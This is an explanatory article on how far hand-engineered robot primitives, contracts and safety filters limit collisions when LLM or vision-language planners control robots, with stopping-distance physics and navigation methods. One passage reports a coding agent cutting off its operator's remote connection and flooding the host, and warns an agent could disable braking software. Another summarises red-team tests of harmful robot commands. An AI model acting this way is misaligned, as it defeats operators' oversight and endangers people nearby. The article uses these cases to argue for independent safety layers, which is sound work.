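# Engineered robot primitives under learned planners: how far they limit collisions

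## Planners, primitives and collisions

Robots that follow ordinary instructions ("put the mug on the drying rack") now often run on two kinds of software. A trained model takes in camera images and the instruction and picks the next action. Routines that engineers wrote by hand then carry out the action by driving the wheels, moving the arm or applying the brakes. The model can handle kitchens and requests that nobody programmed it for, but it sometimes picks a bad action. The routines do only a few things, but engineers can read and test them and build limits into them. Engineers hope these limits will hold whatever the model picks, so that a bad choice leads to a failed task rather than a collision.

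A *learned planner* is a trained model, often a language model or a vision-language model (one that takes images as well as text), that chooses which actions a robot takes and in what order. A *primitive* is a pre-engineered routine for one kind of movement, which the planner calls by name with a few parameters, such as a destination. A *collision* is unintended contact between the robot, or whatever it carries, and a person or an object. Knocking over a glass while reaching for a mug is a collision, but gripping the mug is not, because the task requires that contact.

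Suppose a kitchen robot has wheels, one arm and four primitives: go_to drives to a point on a map, pick grasps a named object, place sets it down at a given location, and stop halts everything. If someone wants the mug on the table moved to the drying rack, the language model directing the robot sends go_to(table), pick(mug), go_to(rack) and place(rack). It sends one call at a time and waits for a report on each before sending the next.

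Boston Dynamics' *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics* describes how Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, picked up shoes and soda cans in a house under the direction of a Google model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5. The model could only send Spot from place to place, take pictures, identify objects, grasp them and put them down. Each of these tools was a short script that translated the model's request into calls to Spot's existing software, which did the walking, navigating and grasping. The tools also returned messages to the model, such as "I can't pick up something while my hand is full." Boston Dynamics calls the work an experimental step and not a hardened application. Its engineers found that small changes in the wording of the tool descriptions noticeably improved the model's choices. This sensitivity is convenient for developers, but a little worrying where the choices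 need to be dependable.

### The parts and how fast they run

Every other part of the kitchen robot relies on data from its sensors, which are cameras, a laser scanner that measures the distance to objects around the base, and encoders that track the wheels and joints. The language model is the top layer. Below it, the primitives turn its calls, such as go_to(rack), into a stream of wheel speeds. At the bottom, motor controllers adjust the current in each motor until the wheel or joint moves at the commanded speed.

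The planner is by far the slowest of these. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) had language models steer a small wheeled robot indoors by calling tools. In two of the logs they printed, 6 and 10 seconds pass between one call and the next, which gives only an order of magnitude for the planner's speed. A robot driving at half a metre per second covers three to five metres in that time. While the *Butter-Bench* robot moved, its cameras captured one picture a second for the model.

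Newer planners are quicker. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe a model that processes continuous video and plans the next step while the robot carries out the current one. They claim sub-second latency, which closes much of the gap in speed. But when the model is tested on finding the moment an event happens in a video, its answer is off by 0.96 seconds on average, time in which the robot could drive about half a metre.

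The layers beneath the planner run much faster. Nav2's *Controller Server*, the part of an open-source navigation package that steers a robot along its path, runs 20 times a second by default. The wheels get a new command every 50 milliseconds, or every 2.5 centimetres at half a metre per second. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* reports that its humanoid gets 200 sets of joint targets a second and, at the lowest level, 1,000 actuator commands a second. A humanoid also has to keep its balance, so a wheeled kitchen robot could probably use lower rates.

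If a toddler walks in front of the robot one second after the model calls go_to(rack), the toddler's safety depends on the primitive or on something beneath it. The model may make the right decision too late to prevent a collision.

### What counts as a primitive

A hand-written pick might compute a grasp point from the camera's depth image, plan a path for the arm around nearby objects, and close the gripper until a sensor registers enough force. If the arm must stay below a certain speed, a line of code sets that limit. A *learned skill* can do the same job under the same name, but a neural network trained on demonstrations or by trial and error produces the movement, and no engineer can point to a line that limits the speed. The planner calls both in the same way. Hansen and Xu, for example, invite developers to declare either a navigation interface or a trained action model as a tool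 for their planner. A list of tool names therefore doesn't show how much engineering went into each one.

The vocabulary gets in the way here, since much of robotics uses "movement primitive" for something else. Gutierrez, Cloud and Beksi (2026), in *Movement Primitives in Robotics*, survey more than 700 papers on movements that a robot acquires from human demonstrations, and they set these against the traditional preprogrammed kind. The best-known type, the dynamic movement primitive, treats each joint as a weight on a damped spring that pulls it towards a goal:

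τ · du/dt = a(b(g − x) − u) + (g − x₀) · f, with τ · dx/dt = u

Here x is the joint's position, u its velocity (scaled by the duration τ), x₀ the start and g the goal. Engineers set a and b so that the joint settles at the goal without overshooting. The robot learns the term f from the demonstration. This term pushes the joint along a path shaped like the one the human showed, and fades to zero by the end of the movement.

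That makes it a hybrid, in which the engineered spring brings the movement to g and the demonstration determines the path. The equation has no term for obstacles, so a chair that was absent during the demonstration has no effect on the path. Gutierrez and colleagues describe later versions that add an engineered term to steer around obstacles. Below, "primitive" without a qualifier means the hand-written kind.

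A *vision-language-action model* (VLA) is trained to turn camera images and an instruction directly into motion commands, without using primitives. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presents a VLA that can control a whole humanoid, from the feet to the fingers of a hand with 22 degrees of freedom. Manually programming a pick primitive for such a hand seems impractical.

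### From obstacle avoidance to language models

Building a robot's control system on top of collision avoidance is an old idea. In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) built the system in layers, starting with a level 0 that only avoided contact. This layer treated each sonar echo as a repulsive force that weakened with the square of the distance. The robot moved away when the combined force was significant, and a separate module halted it if an object lay directly ahead. Once Brooks had debugged this layer, he left it unchanged and added layers above it for wandering and for heading towards distant places. The robot spent some hours in a laboratory and a machine room without hitting anything, although he concedes that the moving obstacles were deliberately kept slow.

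In Brooks's subsumption architecture, higher layers could suppress signals in the lower ones and substitute their own. The wandering layer did this to the module that made the robot run away from obstacles, replacing its commands with a heading that still took the obstacles into account, but it left the halt signal unchanged. This works as long as the higher layer avoids obstacles as reliably as the one it overrides, which nobody can promise of a learned planner. Subsumption therefore isn't quite the safety layer that a learned planner needs, because that layer must be able to override the planner. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, quotes an early critique of subsumption by Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone: "Sometimes the low level should override higher levels."

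Gat's chapter describes the next development, an arrangement that at least three groups reached more or less independently around 1990. A *controller* holds a library of hand-written "primitive behaviors", such as following a wall or driving to a destination while avoiding collisions. A *sequencer* picks one of them and supplies its parameters. A *deliberator* handles slow tasks such as planning a route, and the robot may change behaviour several times before the deliberator returns an answer. Gat accepted that controller code on a real robot will sometimes fail, but wanted it at least to detect every failure so that a higher layer could recover. Spot's plain-English message that its hand is full follows the same principle.

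From 2022, projects such as SayCan and Code as Policies used language models to choose the primitives. In an example from Google's *Gemini 2.5 for robotics and embodied intelligence*, the model receives a description of a robot's programming interface and the task of getting a banana into a bowl. It writes two workable plans. One is to carry the banana to the bowl and drop it, and the other, which nobody had to program, is to lift the banana, slide the bowl underneath and then drop it. But a model used this way does the sequencer's job at roughly the deliberator's speed, which Gat had advised against. He wanted the sequencer to avoid any computation that takes long compared with how fast the surroundings change.

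VLAs then removed, or at least shifted, the boundary between planning and movement. In Google's 2026 system, a reasoning model still plans the steps, but it now passes them to a VLA instead of a library of routines. Figure has gone further with Helix 02, which is learned at every level, and the company says that the lowest network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-engineered C++. Figure argues that separate controllers for walking and reaching force a robot to walk, stop, stabilise, reach and walk again, with slow and brittle handovers in between. In a demonstration that *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* (Ngo, 2026) dates to 27 January, the robot emptied and refilled a dishwasher in four minutes and 61 actions, and at one point shut a drawer with its hip. The demonstration shows a real gain in what a robot can do with its body, but it provides almost no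 evidence about collisions. *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*, from The Decoder, points out that the company gave no error rates or number of attempts, and that the dishes were plastic.

### Three ways to bound a planner

An engineer can limit which actions the planner can select, check the parameters it supplies, or override its commands while the robot moves. Each method catches different mistakes at a different time.

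Before the robot is switched on, engineers limit which primitives the planner can call. The kitchen robot has no primitive for throwing, so the language model cannot make it throw a mug. Spot had the same protection, because the model could control it only through the functions in its interface. This restriction is easy to implement and reliable, but it leaves many collisions possible. For example, the robot could drive into someone's ankles using only go_to, which is a permitted primitive.

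A parameter check runs when a call arrives. If the model calls go_to with a point inside the cooker, the routine can check its map and reject the call. Sharrock and colleagues ran a check of this type in one of their tasks, where the robot could travel at most four metres per command. They meant it as a test of planning rather than a safety measure, but it gives an idea of how much such a check can hinder a planner. The models, all from 2025, kept choosing points on a straight line to the target, even when walls were in the way. They failed so consistently that the researchers dropped the cap from their other tasks and attributed the best model's 60% success rate with the cap to luck. A parameter check also uses only the information the robot had when the call arrived, so it can't account for a toddler who walks into the robot's path afterwards.

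A low-level primitive can also override commands from the layers above it. Alfred, a robot that Gat describes from a 1993 contest, always ran a few lines of code that stopped it when an obstacle was close in front and slowed it when an obstacle was somewhat further off, whatever the higher layers had selected. Its speed could climb again only after a run of clear readings. Nav2's *Collision Monitor* is a modern example of the same approach. It sits between the driving controller and the wheels, monitors zones around the robot, and passes each speed command through, scales it down or sets it to zero. If several zones trigger at once, it applies the most drastic response. One pass takes about 4 to 5 milliseconds with a simple laser scan and up to about 20 with a dense cloud of depth points, so it fits between two commands from a controller that sends 20 a second. However, it runs on an ordinary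 processor and, according to Nav2's documentation, does not provide hard real-time safety certification.

A VLA that issues motor commands does not choose actions from a fixed list or fill in parameters, so the override is the only one of these measures that still applies to it directly. Engineers call such an override a *safety filter*. Some filters use control barrier functions, which limit how fast a robot may approach an unsafe state. The learned planner can also do some of the monitoring. Parada reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2 detects people nearby and stops the robot if they come too close. This is useful, but it does not limit what the planner can do, because it fails whenever the planner does.

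The same goes for instructions in the prompt. In *Butter-Bench* a model sent the robot down a flight of stairs. It began to avoid stairs once the researchers told it that the robot had wheels. But models often failed to tell stairs from ramps, and they were clumsy at small movements. One model drove the robot off the edge of some stairs while moving it closer to take a picture and warn the researchers about them. Driving was a permitted action, and no lower-level control stopped the wheels in time.

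## How a fixed set of primitives bounds a planner

The case for putting engineered primitives under a learned planner rests on a short deductive argument with five premises:

1. The planner can move the robot only by calling primitives.
2. Each primitive avoids collision whenever its stated conditions hold.
3. The robot senses correctly whether those conditions hold.
4. Each primitive ends in a state from which the next one, or stopping, is safe.
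5. The fallback, the engineered action (usually braking) that the robot takes when a check fails, does no harm.

If all five are true, no plan, however bad, causes a collision that the conditions exclude.

To see why, suppose a plan did cause such a collision, and consider the first one. The planner can only call primitives, so at that moment the robot was running a primitive, standing still between two calls, or carrying out its fallback. The fallback does no harm, and every primitive ends in a state where standing still is safe, so the robot must have been running a primitive. It runs a primitive only while its sensors show that the primitive's conditions hold, and the sensors are right. But a primitive doesn't collide while its conditions hold, so the collision can't have happened.

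The argument doesn't cover every collision. Someone can trip over the robot while it is parked, and no condition on its driving rules that out. The argument also doesn't cover harm that builds up over several steps, each safe by itself.

### Dropping one premise at a time

Suppose an engineer left a test function, set_wheel_speed, in the kitchen robot's interface, and the planner uses it to drive the robot towards the table at one metre per second. None of the checks inside go_to run, because the planner didn't call go_to.

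Now suppose the test function is removed and go_to has only one condition, that the laser scanner detects a clear floor ahead. The scanner sweeps the room at ankle height, but the tabletop sticks out at 75 centimetres. The condition holds and the scanner works correctly, yet the robot drives its arm into the edge of the table. Premise 2 is false here because the engineers chose a condition that doesn't rule out the collision.

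A glass door causes a different failure, which breaks premise 3. "Nothing in the way" is the right condition this time, but much of the scanner's light passes through the glass, so the robot wrongly registers the condition as met.

Premise 4 is probably the easiest to overlook, since each primitive can pass its own tests while the combination fails. For example, pick might finish with the arm stretched out over the table and the mug in the gripper, which is an acceptable end state for pick. If go_to(rack) then turns the base, the arm can sweep a kettle off the table.

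Finally, a toddler steps out and go_to brakes hard. The wheels stop in time, but the full mug slides out of the gripper and hits the child. Contact with something the robot carries counts as a collision, so the fallback has caused one.

### Contracts for go_to and pick

A *contract* puts the premises into a form that engineers can test. It lists the conditions a primitive needs at the start, what it keeps true while running, and the state in which it ends. For the kitchen robot, two contracts might look like this (the numbers are only illustrative):

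| | go_to(place) | pick(object) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter | A place named on the robot's map | An object that the camera has located within the last second |
| Conditions at the start | A route exists with 10 cm to spare on each side; the arm is folded inside the outline of the base; the gripper is empty or holds its load upright; all sensors deliver fresh data | The wheels are locked; the gripper is empty; the object is within reach and weighs under 1 kg; an arm path exists that stays 3 cm from everything else; nobody is within reach of the arm |
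| True throughout | The robot can stop inside the space its sensors show to be clear; speed is at most 0.5 m/s; the arm stays folded | The wheels stay locked; nobody comes within reach of the arm; the hand moves at most 0.25 m/s; only the fingers touch anything, and only the named object |
| State at the end | Standing still at the place, arm folded, load unchanged | Standing still, arm folded, with the object upright in the gripper or the gripper empty |
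| Fallback | Brake gently enough to keep hold of the load, stand still, report why | Freeze the arm, keep the grip, report why |

The kettle is safe under these contracts because pick ends with the arm folded and go_to starts only with the arm folded. Engineers could check all 16 ordered pairs of four primitives by hand, but not all the pairs of several hundred. For a set that large, they could require every primitive to end in the same resting state, with the robot standing still and its arm folded, and then check each primitive once against that state. The robot would then have to fold its arm after every grasp, even when the next object is right beside the last one.

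Writing the contracts out also exposes some problems. A camera can't weigh a mug, so the engineers would have to replace the weight condition with one the robot can measure, such as the load on the wrist after lifting the mug a centimetre. The fallback for pick is also a compromise, because keeping the grip is right if the fingers hold a glass but wrong if they have closed on somebody's hand. And once the arm has frozen halfway, the robot is safe but stuck, because go_to won't start and none of the four primitives simply folds the arm.

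Mismatched end states are a problem in current systems. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that write programs for robots, describes a test of learned skills on household tasks. One picking skill succeeded 96.5% of the time by itself, but when an agent chained skills together, the robot completed an average of only 19.5% of the planned steps across ten tasks. A major cause was that the solo tests had started the skills from carefully chosen states, which the chain didn't reproduce. Another system, BATON, checks a readiness condition before each call to a learned skill and restores the scene if the previous step has disturbed it. It completed 63.5% of 26 long tasks, against 23.1% for a comparable system. These figures measure task completion, not collisions, but a hand-written primitive that starts from the wrong state would have the same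 problem.

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes contracts that a monitor enforces while the robot works. They contain *guards*, which the monitor checks before an action, *invariants*, which it checks afterwards, and *abort conditions*, which it checks both times. Any violation halts the robot, and the monitor then rejects every further action, so the planner can't override the halt. But if one action is a whole go_to call, the robot may drive several metres between the two checks, and the monitor would record a collision with a toddler instead of preventing it. The loop inside go_to therefore still has to check the conditions while the robot moves.

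### Choosing from a list

Whether premise 1 is true depends on the interface between the planner and the robot. The tightest interface is a fixed list. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, presented SayCan, in which a language model scored skills with labels such as "pick up the sponge" instead of writing an answer of its own. They proposed 551 skills for a kitchen robot and used the ones that worked best. At each step the robot ran the skill π with the highest product of two probabilities:

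π = argmax p(c | s, ℓ) · p(ℓ | i)

Here ℓ is the skill's label, i the user's instruction, s the current state and c the event that the skill succeeds. The language model supplied p(ℓ | i), the probability that the label is a sensible next step. A second network, trained by trial and error, estimated p(c | s, ℓ), the probability that the skill would succeed from the current state. The system then added the chosen label to the prompt and repeated the process until it chose "done".

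Suppose someone asks the kitchen robot for the mug, which is on a table across the room. The language model gives "pick up the mug" a score of 0.6 and "go to the table" a score of 0.3. From where the robot stands, the estimated chances of success are 0.05 for picking up the mug and 0.9 for going to the table. Multiplying each score by its chance of success gives 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot drives to the table first. In Ahn and colleagues' tests on 101 instructions, human raters judged 84% of the plans correct when the planner used the success estimates and 67% when it didn't.

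Google's *Towards Helpful Robots* presents the restriction to pre-selected responses as a safety benefit. The restriction does make the robot safer, for the same reason that the kitchen robot can't throw a mug, but it limits only which skill labels the planner can choose. SayCan's skills were neural networks that could output arm movements in every direction, gripper commands and base movements, so a skill labelled "pick up the can" could have driven the robot into the counter. SayCan satisfied premise 1 fairly well but did not guarantee premise 2.

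The success estimate doesn't fill this gap, because it doesn't account for safety. Ahn and colleagues defined the training reward as 1 if the robot carried out the command and 0 if it didn't, so a robot that picks up a can earns the full reward even if it knocks over a glass on the way. The skills were also less robust than the planner. When the team moved from a mock kitchen to a real one, correct plans fell only from 84% to 81%, but completed tasks fell from 74% to 60%.

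Google Research's *PaLM-SayCan* demonstration page describes the permitted commands as safe for a robot to perform. It also lists hardware safety layers, an emergency stop and "move-to-contact" behaviours, so the team evidently didn't rely on restricting commands alone.

### Filling typed slots

A list needs a separate entry for each combination of action and object. Typed slots avoid this by having the planner pick a primitive and fill in its parameters. Software then checks that each value has the right type.

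In *Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agents* (2026), a developer writes a contract before deployment that defines each skill's typed parameters and its conditions for success, running and failure. The planner, a coding agent, gets five tools. Four return information, such as the skill library, and the fifth submits a plan. The agent can choose skills, set their parameters and arrange their order, but it can't change a skill's code or bypass the software that runs it. Before the robot moves, a validation gate checks that the plan has the right syntax, uses only permitted operators and existing skills, and supplies values of the right type.

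This is good support for premise 1, but a type check doesn't distinguish safe values from dangerous ones. If go_to accepts two numbers, then (2.0, 3.5) has the right type whether it lies in the middle of the floor or inside the cooker. The contract above avoids the problem by accepting only named places, but then the robot can't follow a request to move a little to the left. An interface that accepts coordinates must also check them against the map.

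A text interface restricts a planner even less. In Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5, for example, a reasoning model sends instructions in ordinary language to a vision-language-action model (VLA). The interface accepts any sentence and provides no guarantees about the resulting movement.

### Writing free code

In *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a language model wrote Python programs that called perception and movement functions. The programs could contain loops and arithmetic, which made the robot much more flexible. Before running a program, the software checked that it contained no import statements, no names beginning with two underscores and no calls to exec or eval, which run text as code. These checks protect the computer but don't restrict how the robot moves.

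One of the printed programs sets the robot's velocity directly, which is the type of motor call that premise 1 rules out. The program moves the robot to the right until the camera detects an apple. If the detector misses the apple, nothing in the program ends the movement, and the robot keeps moving until it hits a wall or a person, or some lower layer stops it.

A program that uses only the fixed primitives can still act unsafely if it passes one of them a wrong coordinate. Asked to move a red block "a bit to the right", the model added 0.1 to the block's position. That is 10 centimetres, since 0.05 stands for 5 centimetres in the same set of examples, and it is too far if the block is near the edge of the table. A place primitive that checks for a surface under the target would reject the call. Without that check, the block would fall to the floor or onto someone's foot. Liang and colleagues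 acknowledge that they can't tell in advance whether a program will be correct.

Developers can also write limits into the prompt. *How to Prompt Your Robot*, a follow-up to Code as Policies, recommends this and gives the example of a rule that speed must not exceed 1 metre per second. Such rules improve plans. In a sorting task where each of two arms could reach only the nearest bin, GPT-4's planning success rose from 10% to 99% after two or three rounds of human feedback on the prompt. But a rule in the prompt doesn't guarantee that every plan will follow it. An engineer could instead enforce the speed limit inside the velocity function, by dividing the velocity by its own magnitude whenever the magnitude exceeds 1. The limit would then hold whatever speed the model's plan specified.

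Whether free-form code breaks premise 1 depends on which functions the code can call. If it can call only go_to, pick, place and stop, and each of them runs its own checks, then loops and arithmetic just give the planner more ways to choose calls.

### What has replaced the 2022 systems

SayCan and Code as Policies are now mainly of historical interest. The successors surveyed by Li and colleagues range from planners that make typed calls to general coding agents that write, run and repair their own programs. OpenRUA is one of the least restrictive. It gives an unmodified coding agent a terminal, access to the robot's standard messaging system, a description of its sensors and limits, and a few starter scripts. In most episodes the agent writes its own motion control. With Claude Opus 5, it scored 99.0% on CaP-Bench, a test of robot programming in simulation. This suggests that a strong model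 may no longer need ready-made primitives to complete such tasks, so developers may have to justify keeping them on safety grounds alone.

ELEVATE shows that the set of primitives needn't stay fixed either. When a four-legged robot with an arm keeps failing at a task, the coding agent writes a training objective for a new movement skill, trains it in simulation and adds it to the robot's program. On the real robot, the resulting programs succeeded in 18 of 20 trials on one task and 16 of 20 on another. But premise 2 then depends on a skill produced by the planner rather than an engineer. Someone would have to test each new skill before the argument applied to it.

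An agent with access to a terminal may also be able to interfere with the safety software itself. In a preliminary run of another system, RHO, a coding agent cut off the operator's remote connection and flooded the host computer with processes. If the program that brakes the robot runs on the same computer as the agent, the agent could disable it by accident. Premise 1 therefore requires that the braking program have separate permissions and preferably run on separate hardware.

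### What the planner doesn't have to be

None of the five premises concerns the planner's honesty, competence or training. If a random number generator chose the calls, the robot would achieve very little, but it still wouldn't cause an excluded collision. The argument's main attraction is that nobody has to predict how a large neural network will behave in a kitchen it has never seen.

The checks must not rely on evidence from the planner. If pick starts based on the language model's output that nobody is nearby, premise 3 fails whenever that output is wrong.

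Relying on the planner to refuse bad requests is a poor substitute for a fixed set of primitives. Li and colleagues cite simulated tests of seven frontier models, which refused 73% of harmful robot instructions phrased as ordinary text requests. The rate fell to 25% when the models wrote robot programs, and to 18–19% when they commanded positions or joint angles directly. The models refused least often when their output was closest to the motors, where an engineered layer also has the fewest chances to intervene.

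DroneServer, which accepts only validated calls from a language model, shows the value of a check outside the model. In 110 simulated trials, researchers tried to get a drone to leave its permitted zone. The model declined 48 of the commands, the server blocked the other 62, and no drone left the zone. I expect this result to carry over to other models, since the server's check is the same whichever model sends the call. But a fixed boundary is about the easiest condition to check, and it is much harder to check that nobody is within reach of a robot arm.

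### When contracts sometimes fail

Real primitives sometimes violate their contracts. If each call satisfies its contract with probability p, and failures are independent, then n calls all satisfy theirs with probability pⁿ. Putting one mug on the rack took four calls, so five mugs take 20. If p = 0.999, all 20 calls satisfy their contracts with probability 0.98. For 125 mugs, or 500 calls, the probability falls to 0.61.

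To bring the figure for 500 calls up to 0.99, the primitive could fail at most about once in 50,000 calls. As a rule of thumb, ruling out a failure rate above 1 in N by testing, with 95% confidence, takes about 3N trials without a failure. That means 3,000 calls for p = 0.999 and 150,000 for the stricter target. At ten seconds a call, the second test would run nonstop for more than two weeks, and any change to the primitive would require repeating at least part of it.

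A broken contract causes a collision only if something is in the way. If one in a hundred broken contracts leads to a collision, the chance of a collision in 500 calls is about 0.5%. That risk may be acceptable when the robot could hit a mug, but not when it could hit a toddler.

The assumption that calls fail independently is also doubtful. Suppose the scanner is out of alignment on one day in a thousand, and every call breaks its contract on that day but none does on the others. The average success rate per call is still 0.999, but 99.9% of days pass without a failure. The formula overestimates the risk of failure on those days and doesn't predict the day when every call fails.

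The more serious difficulty is that p depends on the planner. An engineer may measure p as 0.999 over a set of test calls, but a planner may make quite different calls. Suppose go_to breaks its contract one time in ten in a narrow gap beside the glass door. A planner that tries the gap ten times has a 65% chance of at least one failure, while one that avoids the gap avoids these failures. FAEA, another system in the survey, runs an unmodified coding agent on robot tasks, and its developers warn that persistent retrying can be hazardous near people. The quality of the plan therefore affects the bound when contracts are imperfect, although it made no difference when they were perfect. A monitor that halts the robot after the first violation limits the damage by preventing further attempts, but the robot then stays stopped until someone restarts it.

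## Navigation primitives and safe speed

The go_to contract guarantees that the kitchen robot can always stop within the space its sensors show to be clear. For driving, premise 2 mostly depends on whether engineers can meet that guarantee. School physics is enough to work out what that requires.

After an obstacle appears, the robot keeps its speed v for a reaction time ρ and covers a distance vρ. The reaction time includes the wait for the next sensor reading, the computation and the delay in the motors. The brakes then take b off the speed every second, so the robot needs v/b seconds to come to rest. Its average speed during that time is v/2, which makes the braking distance v²/(2b). The whole stopping distance is

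d = vρ + v²/(2b)

A delivery robot that drives at 1.5 m/s, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1.5 m/s² needs 1.05 metres to stop. It covers 0.3 metres before it starts to brake and 0.75 metres while braking. With the same reaction time and brakes, the kitchen robot would need 0.18 metres at its limit of 0.5 m/s.

Avoiding a collision is much harder when a person is walking towards the robot. The delivery robot takes 1.2 seconds to stop, and a person approaching at 1.6 m/s covers another 1.92 metres in that time. The robot therefore has to detect the person from 2.97 metres away, nearly two thirds of which is due to the person's movement.

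Engineers can also solve the equation for the speed. If the clear distance ahead is C, the robot may drive at most at

v = √(b²ρ² + 2bC) − bρ

With half a metre clear, that gives a limit of about 0.96 m/s, which is fine if the obstacle is a chair. If it is a person walking towards the robot, the limit drops to 0.14 m/s, and the robot can barely move.

The result depends on accurate values of ρ and b. If a wet floor halves the braking deceleration, the delivery robot needs 1.8 metres to stop instead of 1.05. The kitchen robot's contract also requires it to brake gently enough to keep hold of a full mug, so its b must be that gentler deceleration, not the maximum its tyres allow.

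Industrial safety standards use the same sum, which they call the *protective separation distance*. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, adds up how far a person moves while the robot reacts and stops, how far the robot moves while reacting, and how far it moves while braking. For the delivery robot, these are the 1.92, 0.3 and 0.75 metres given above. The specification then adds allowances for how far someone can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects them, and for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. The 2.97 metres leaves out these allowances, so it is a minimum that holds only if the sensors are perfect. ISO carried the method over into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, its standard for industrial robots.

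### The dynamic window approach

A speed limit doesn't determine where the robot steers. *Controlling Synchro-drive Robots with the Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance* (Fox, Burgard and Thrun, 1996) proposed a method that chooses speed and direction together. A robot that keeps its forward speed v and turning rate ω constant drives along a circle of radius v/ω, so each pair (v, ω) corresponds to one arc on the floor. The museum guide RHINO, described in *Experiences with an interactive museum tour-guide robot* (Burgard, Cremers and colleagues, 1999), picked a new pair every quarter of a second.

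The robot started with the "window", the set of speed and turning-rate pairs its motors could reach before the next decision. For example, a robot driving at 0.5 m/s that can speed up or slow down at 1 m/s² can reach any speed from 0.25 to 0.75 m/s in a quarter of a second. Its turning rate is limited in a similar way.

The robot then removes every pair from which it could no longer stop in time. Suppose a chair stands 25 centimetres straight ahead and an arc to the left is clear for a metre. With a reaction time of 0.25 seconds and braking at 1.5 m/s², the robot discards straight options faster than 0.57 m/s but keeps the whole range up to 0.75 m/s on the left arc.

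Finally, it scores the remaining pairs. RHINO used a weighted sum of forward speed, heading towards the target and free space ahead. If each is scored from 0 to 1, driving straight at 0.5 m/s might score 0.67 for speed, 1 for heading and 0.25 for free space, and turning left at 0.75 m/s might score 1, 0.8 and 1. With equal weights, the left turn scores higher, by 2.8 to 1.92. If heading counts ten times as much as each of the others, driving straight scores higher, by 10.92 to 10.

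Neither choice will hit the chair, because the robot has already discarded the pairs that would. Bad weights can make the robot hesitate or take needless detours, but they can't bring back a discarded pair, so the scoring is a sensible place for a learned component. In *Dynamic Adaptive Dynamic Window Approach*, Dobrevski and Skočaj use a neural network to set the weights according to the surroundings, while the engineered part still determines which movements are allowed.

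The dynamic window approach does not guarantee that the robot will reach its destination. *A Provably Convergent Dynamic Window Approach to Obstacle Avoidance* (Ögren and Leonard, 2002) describes it as safe by construction, but points out that in some constructed cases the robot never arrives. A typical example is a U-shaped obstacle, where every arc that starts towards the target ends at a wall. RHINO had a separate route planner to avoid such places.

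A more serious limitation is that the original method treats every obstacle as stationary. *The Dynamic Window Approach to Collision Avoidance* (Fox, Burgard and Thrun, 1997) reports that the method controlled RHINO safely among people at up to 95 cm/s, so frequent updates evidently compensate for some of the error. But the method still sets the same speed limit for a person walking towards the robot as for a chair, so a go_to that relies on the original rule can prevent collisions with furniture but not always with people.

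### Libraries of precomputed trajectories

Engineers can also prepare the candidate movements in advance. Suppose the kitchen robot stores 200 short paths, each with a speed for every point along it and a list of the floor squares the robot's body would cover. Several times a second, the robot marks the squares where its scanner detects something, drops every path that crosses one, and follows the remaining path that brings it closest to the goal. If every path ends with the robot stopped, it can always finish the current one and wait.

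A *trajectory library* of this kind makes testing easier because engineers can run all 200 paths with a full mug in the gripper and delete any that cause a spill. But the robot may be unable to enter a gap it would fit through because none of its paths has the right shape.

Short paths also limit how far ahead a robot plans. *STITCHER* (Levy and Lopez, 2025) explains that such planners can behave poorly in complicated surroundings, and that other researchers have therefore searched for chains of short segments that reach the goal. Such searches can take seconds. The STITCHER planner computes its segments from formulas instead of loading them from a library, and in simulation it found safe paths through two 50 by 50 metre environments within a few milliseconds. Levy and Lopez also tested it on a quadrotor flying at up to 63 km/h (17.5 m/s). Even braking at 10 m/s², an aircraft at that speed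 would need about 15 metres to stop, so a path that covers only the next five metres can't establish that the aircraft is safe.

Levy and Lopez criticise many competing planners because their computing time has no limit known in advance. This matters for collisions as well as speed, because computing time is part of ρ, and if ρ has no upper limit, neither does the stopping distance. A slow planner is still acceptable if a faster layer can brake in the meantime.

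### Stop and slow-down zones

Nav2's Collision Monitor is one such layer, and it can override the driving controller. It takes data directly from the sensors, bypassing the map and the path planner, so a mistake in either doesn't affect it. It is meant for obstacles that appear suddenly or approach very fast.

A stop or slow-down zone triggers when more than a set number of sensor points fall inside it. The package summary from ROS, the open-source robotics software that Nav2 runs on, also lists an approach model, which estimates the time until the robot reaches an obstacle and slows the robot to keep that time above a chosen minimum.

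The zones prevent collisions only if their size matches the stopping distance. The example in Nav2's *Using Collision Monitor* has a stop zone that reaches 0.4 metres ahead of the robot's reference point and a slow-down zone that reaches 0.6 metres. If the robot's front edge is 0.2 metres ahead of that point, the stop zone leaves 0.2 metres for stopping. With the reaction time and brakes from the first example, the robot can stop within that distance at speeds up to about 0.53 m/s. The kitchen robot would therefore stop in time, but the delivery robot, at 1.5 m/s, would hit the obstacle, because it needs 1.05 metres to stop and even the slow-down zone leaves only 0.4. If an engineer copies the example settings onto a faster robot, the monitor will work as configured but react too late.

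Both zones in the example also lie entirely ahead of the reference point, so they don't protect anyone when the robot reverses. Nav2 suggests circular zones for robots that can drive in any direction.

The approach model adapts to speed, but it needs the same check. ROS gives half a second as one possible minimum time to collision. Above 0.9 m/s, a robot with the delivery robot's brakes and reaction time needs more distance to stop than it travels in half a second. The model also estimates the remaining time from the robot's own speed, so it overestimates that time when someone is walking towards the robot.

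Certified safety scanners do a similar job on industrial vehicles, and their hardware has to meet a specified level of reliability. An engineer can use both by making the uncertified Collision Monitor's zones slightly larger than the scanner's, so that the robot usually slows down before the scanner has to stop it.

### What the proofs establish

Tests of a robot cover only the situations that testers thought to try. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved that a class of driving controllers avoids collisions, and checked the proofs with the theorem prover KeYmaera. Their model combines the controller's decisions with the equations for the robot's motion.

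In the model, the robot may brake at any time, and it may stay where it is if it has stopped. It may accelerate along a new arc only if its distance to every obstacle is greater than

v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1) · (Aε²/2 + εv)

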